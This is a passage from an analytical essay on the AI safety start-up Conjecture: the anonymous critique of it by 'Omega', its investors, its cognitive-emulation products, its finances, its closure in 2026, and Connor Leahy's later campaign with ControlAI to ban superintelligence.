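The remaining dispute is about emphasis. The founders publicly announced the company as an alignment start-up, so its backers almost certainly knew about that aim. Most founders also stress different things to different audiences. The difference in emphasis would matter more if Conjecture had promised each group that its own aim would take priority in any conflict, but nobody in the thread described such a promise. If the researcher's memory was accurate, the investors had the most reason to complain. Safety funders would still have had cause for concern, because investors who had been promised products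 would expect them.

### Conjecture's reply and the alleged leak

Omega's post ends with Conjecture's response to Omega's draft. The company's executives called the draft "a hit piece, whether intentional or not" and declined to answer it point by point. They objected that Omega had hidden the details of private conversations so thoroughly that nobody could respond. They said some of the criticism was out of date, but agreed that their research output had been weak. They offered to debate anyone publicly and suggested that Omega rewrite the post as a set of questions.

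The executives did not respond to the ownership figures or explain how they would balance profit and safety. They rejected the idea that investors were driving the race. In their view, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because those companies had always wanted to. The executives thought anyone who cared about slowing the race should push for a ban and oppose the three companies.

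If that is right, it weakens part of Omega's case. Omega had used OpenAI as an example of a safety-minded organisation that ended up advancing capabilities, and a company that always meant to build AGI is poor evidence that investors corrupt good intentions. But it does not show that a company with better intentions could resist its investors. One of the executives' own examples also supports Omega's case. They quoted an Anthropic pitch deck in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead to catch. A pitch deck is written for investors, so Anthropic evidently thought investors would pay for a lead. Omega replied that the other companies were worrying too, but that this did not answer its concerns about Conjecture.

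The executives also accused Omega of drawing most of the draft from a leak of the confidential talks with the Future Fund and its regrantors in August 2022. They argued that either someone had passed the material to Omega or one of the authors had taken part in the talks. They offered to publish the whole Slack channel if the other participants agreed.

Omega denied that most of the post came from those discussions, saying that more than 90% rested on public information and their own views, formed through conversations with Conjecture and others in the field. Readers could not check all of this material, because not all of it was public. Omega identified two passages that Conjecture might have had in mind. They removed one about its early research priorities and deleted the figures from another about its growth plans. They said the accusation about the two pitches came from elsewhere.

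These edits suggest that Omega had at least some information that overlapped with the private discussions. Omega did not say how it had obtained this information, or whether either member had been a regrantor. A regrantor who had already decided against funding Conjecture would have known a lot about the company, but would also have had a reason to defend that decision.

### The argument about anonymity

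In *against anonymous hit pieces*, an anonymous user called for Omega to disclose their funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest immediately. The user accepted that anonymity can protect whistleblowers, but objected to anonymous people recommending that an organisation stop hiring or lose its funding. A small panel of trusted people from different organisations could check the credentials and interests of anonymous critics without revealing their names.

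Another commenter noted that the user had apparently created a throwaway account to make this complaint. The commenter suggested that if people were afraid even to criticise Omega under their own names, Omega's fear of retaliation was probably justified. The user saw no inconsistency and offered to go through the same checks.

A panel would have been useful because it could have established whether either author worked for a competitor or had taken part in the August discussions, and perhaps whether the sources for the two pitches were independent. Full public disclosure would have been riskier, because few people work in AI safety and readers could easily identify someone from a list of employers and funders. Omega had also pointed out that Conjecture's support for training programmes in London might make participants reluctant to criticise it.

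Readers were divided. At one point the post had a net score of 113 on the Effective Altruism Forum and 13 on LessWrong, from a similar number of votes. The non-technical author later wrote in Omega's short posts on the Forum that the reception had been much more critical than expected and that the past few days had been tough. The author regretted not explaining at the start why they were writing the series.

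Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, strongly disagreed with much of what Omega had written about Redwood and Conjecture. But he had been considering a post about his own substantial concerns about Conjecture, and he offered to help with future critiques. "Especially post-FTX", he wanted more people to examine organisations in the field and to discuss their leaders' character, which he thought was the most important part of the post. Omega thanked him and planned to write about Anthropic next, but a later commenter regretted that the series had stopped.

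## What the company and its investors did afterwards

Omega expected Conjecture to struggle with its products and then turn to training larger language models. The first prediction looks roughly right, since Conjecture had a new main product within eighteen months of Omega's post, and Leahy announced in March 2026 that the project was drawing to a close. The second looks wrong, because the company's published plans moved away from very large models, though a shortage of money could explain that change as well as principle does.

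### From transcription to "cognitive software"

*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* judged that Verbalize, the transcription service, had not yet succeeded commercially, and attributed this to its release only a few months earlier. It is unclear how many customers Verbalize later found. A later Conjecture product page advertised a different tool, Tactics, and custom work for large companies, but did not mention Verbalize.

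Tactics grew out of cognitive emulation, which Conjecture had announced as its main safety proposal in February 2023, four months before Omega's post. Cognitive emulation breaks a job into the small steps a person would take. Language models handle only the steps that need them, ordinary software does the rest, and a person can read and correct each step. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) contrasts this with the usual approach of training one very capable model, making it as general as possible and letting it act on its own.

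A business checking its suppliers' invoices might use one model to copy the prices from each invoice, a normal program to add them up, and a second model to find the matching clause in the contract. If the answer is wrong, an employee can see which step failed. With a single large model, the employee would see only the wrong answer and perhaps an explanation that didn't reflect how the model had reached it.

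The approach depends on each step being extremely reliable. If every step works 95% of the time and failures are independent, a chain of ten steps works only about 60% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the chain works about 99% of the time. In *2 Years*, Leahy (2024) claimed that the building blocks would run with "perfect accuracy" and that a system could carry out ten simple tasks in order without ever failing. He gave no test results to support these claims.

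Leahy also described a narrower goal than the one in the company's original announcement. Conjecture was now working on control, by which he meant building AI that does exactly what people tell it to and nothing more. He called control a subproblem of alignment, and he considered alignment far harder and still unsolved. The company had tried many other research ideas, most of which had not worked. It was now "all in" on cognitive emulation and had its first business customers.

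In December 2024, Leahy and Alfour argued in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* that developers should treat AI as software they can test and maintain. Conjecture also published the essay on LessWrong as *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*. The essay set out five phases of work, starting with Tactics, an online service for building and running programs that use language models. A customer could write one line asking a model for "a random fluffy mammal" and get a working program that other software could call. Conjecture had also designed CTAC, a programming language for writing such programs, which it described as an early proof of concept.

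Cognitive emulation was the fifth and last phase. The company said it had already done a fair amount of work on that phase, but in late 2024 its public product was mostly a tool for developers.

### Did Conjecture train frontier models?

Leahy wrote in February 2024 that Conjecture had "built state of the art language models", and the company's *Our Story* mentions a suite of them. Neither statement names a model or gives its size or test scores. "State of the art" can mean that a model is the best of its size or the best at one task, so the phrase doesn't show that Conjecture was close to OpenAI or Anthropic.

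The company's finances make that very unlikely. Sam Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, had cost more than $100 million. Conjecture had the equivalent of nearly $10 million in the bank at the end of that year, and it needed most of that for salaries.

In its roadmap, Conjecture said it wanted to train an "empty language model", which would first learn patterns of language and reasoning but no facts. Developers could then add facts one at a time and check what the model had learned from each. Conjecture said that training such a model from scratch was too expensive, so it chose fine-tuning instead, which means giving an existing model further training. It invited readers to get in touch if they wanted to pay for the more ambitious version.

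So Conjecture's choices did not clearly test Omega's forecast. The company had rejected what it called "uncapped scaling" on principle, but it also couldn't have afforded to compete on scale. A company with ten times as much money might have chosen differently. The empty model shows that money was limiting what Conjecture trained, though it is not really an example of what Omega feared, since its purpose was to make a model's knowledge easier to trace.

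Omega had also described a milder outcome, in which Conjecture relied on the leading developers' models and helped fund those developers. This seems closer to what happened. Tactics let customers switch between model providers and manage their access keys for each, so if it had succeeded, it would have brought those providers business. Conjecture was small enough that the sums were probably trivial to the providers.

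### Staff, money and closure

Conjecture stayed small. Leahy wrote that it had grown from seven people to 20 by February 2024, and Built In's undated directory entry, *Conjecture*, lists 17.

Omega knew of no funding round after the original investment in Conjecture but thought there might have been one. If the large liabilities in the company's 2023 accounts were mostly investors' money that had not yet been converted into shares, Conjecture had probably raised more than $20 million by then. This is only a rough estimate, because liabilities can include other things, such as interest.

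The accounts also show that Conjecture's cash fell by £4.8 million in 2024, to about £2.9 million. At that rate, the company would have run out around August 2025. Leahy didn't announce the closure until March 2026, so Conjecture must have cut its spending, earned more from customers or found new money. The roadmap's request for funding suggests that few investors were ready to provide it.

Leahy was chief executive until the announcement. He then became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, which he had previously advised. The announcement does not mean that Conjecture Ltd had been dissolved by late 2026, because a company can legally exist long after its staff leave. The backers probably lost most of their money, unless somebody bought the company or its technology for far more than its remaining cash.

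If investors changed Conjecture's course before then, the move towards business customers is the most likely example. Leahy called cognitive emulation "the AI businesses actually want to buy", and he was pleased that a safety idea had turned out to be a commercial one. He might have written this because investors were asking about revenue, but he might also have simply needed to pay the staff, and he had planned to sell products from the beginning.

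The timing is weak evidence that investors did not choose the research itself. Leahy traced the first ideas behind cognitive emulation to late summer 2022, when Conjecture was hoping for money from EA funders. Investors may have influenced how the company later marketed the idea, but there is no public account of any of them asking for a change.

### The campaign against superintelligence

While running Conjecture, Leahy also tried to stop other companies from building the most powerful AI. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That November he attended the first international AI Safety Summit, in Britain, after warning that it might fail to deal with systems more capable than people. In late 2024 he, Alfour and three others published *The Compendium*, which argues at length that AI could cause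 human extinction. He later testified to a committee of Canada's House of Commons.

His position did not soften after he left. In *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming*, Ashby (2026) reports that he argued superintelligence should be illegal everywhere. He compared it to nuclear weapons but thought it was worse in one respect, because it would be an adversary even to the country that built it.

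ControlAI works towards the same end. Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote *The Compendium* and had led Conjecture's policy work, founded ControlAI and is its chief executive. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The group says it has written draft bills for Britain and the United States. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI safety organisations, ControlAI emerged from Conjecture in 2023 and has the support of more than 100 British parliamentarians for binding regulation.

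ControlAI's sources of funding are less clear. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source that may be incomplete, says the group has disclosed no major funders and was trying to raise £1 million around the end of 2025. Neither its American arm, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that can lobby freely, nor its British arm, a company without shareholders, has to name its donors publicly.

This makes it difficult to say whether Conjecture's investors paid for the campaign. If Conjecture covered staff or other costs when ControlAI was starting, some of that money would have come from people who were investing in AI elsewhere. A critic who wanted to trace the campaign back to Bankman-Fried would also need evidence that Conjecture covered such costs. FTX collapsed before ControlAI existed, so his money would most plausibly have reached the campaign through whatever remained of his 2022 investment in Conjecture. Even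 if some of it did, he was in no position to direct its use.

The campaign is nonetheless some of the best evidence against investors steering the company. Gross and Friedman were backing many AI start-ups, and in 2023 they bought a cluster of about 2,500 of Nvidia's best chips for those companies to use. A worldwide ban on superintelligence could have cost them much more on such investments than a small stake in Conjecture was worth. They therefore had a reason to stop Leahy's campaign if they could, but he continued it for three years.

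One reason not to rely on this too heavily is that a ban on the most powerful systems might have helped Conjecture's business, which was selling deliberately limited AI to customers who might otherwise have bought from the largest developers. Leahy seems to have been sincere, and he kept campaigning after the business had gone, but an investor who held only Conjecture shares would not necessarily have objected.

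The campaign is also better evidence about the existing investors than about future ones. The founders had enough votes to stop anyone from silencing Leahy, but Omega was largely worried about the next funding round. Many venture funds would probably be reluctant to back a chief executive who wants to outlaw the industry's main ambition. If that reluctance contributed to Conjecture's shortage of money, Leahy kept his independence but the company had less funding as a result, which is roughly the trade-off Omega had in mind.

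### Where the investors went

Three of the seven named backers later took jobs at companies building advanced AI. In June 2024, Gross co-founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Levy and Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist. Gross left a year later and joined Meta's new superintelligence group. Friedman joined the same group in the summer of 2025 to help lead its work on products. Conjecture was still operating, and its chief executive wanted to ban the kind of AI that Gross and Friedman were helping to build.

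Karpathy returned to OpenAI in 2023, left in 2024 to start an education company, Eureka Labs, and reportedly joined Anthropic in May 2026. The Collisons stayed at Stripe, which gains when OpenAI and other AI companies grow because it handles their payments.

These moves show that at least Gross and Friedman did not share Leahy's view of superintelligence by 2025. They are weaker evidence of what the two believed in 2022. ChatGPT came out that November, and the money and attention going into AI then grew enormously. Someone who had doubts about building very powerful AI in early 2022 could have lost them by 2025, or decided that it was coming anyway and it was better to be involved. Meta was also offering some of the largest pay packages in the industry's history.

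The investors' later moves don't all support the same conclusion, either. Safe Superintelligence said it would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence, and that this would protect it from short-term commercial pressure. Gross was therefore willing to spend a year on a plan that delayed profit longer than Conjecture's did. Anthropic also presents itself as focused on safety, though Leahy has criticized it.

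The investors' work before April 2022 is a better guide to their views at the time. Friedman was running GitHub in 2021 when it introduced Copilot, an AI coding assistant built on an OpenAI model. Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI. Both had already worked on making AI more capable, and Leahy would have known this when he accepted their money.

None of this shows what the investors wanted from Conjecture. Angel investors often put small sums into dozens of companies, and they may know that two of those companies disagree about almost everything. Learning these investors' reasons would require seeing their messages to the founders or their investment terms.
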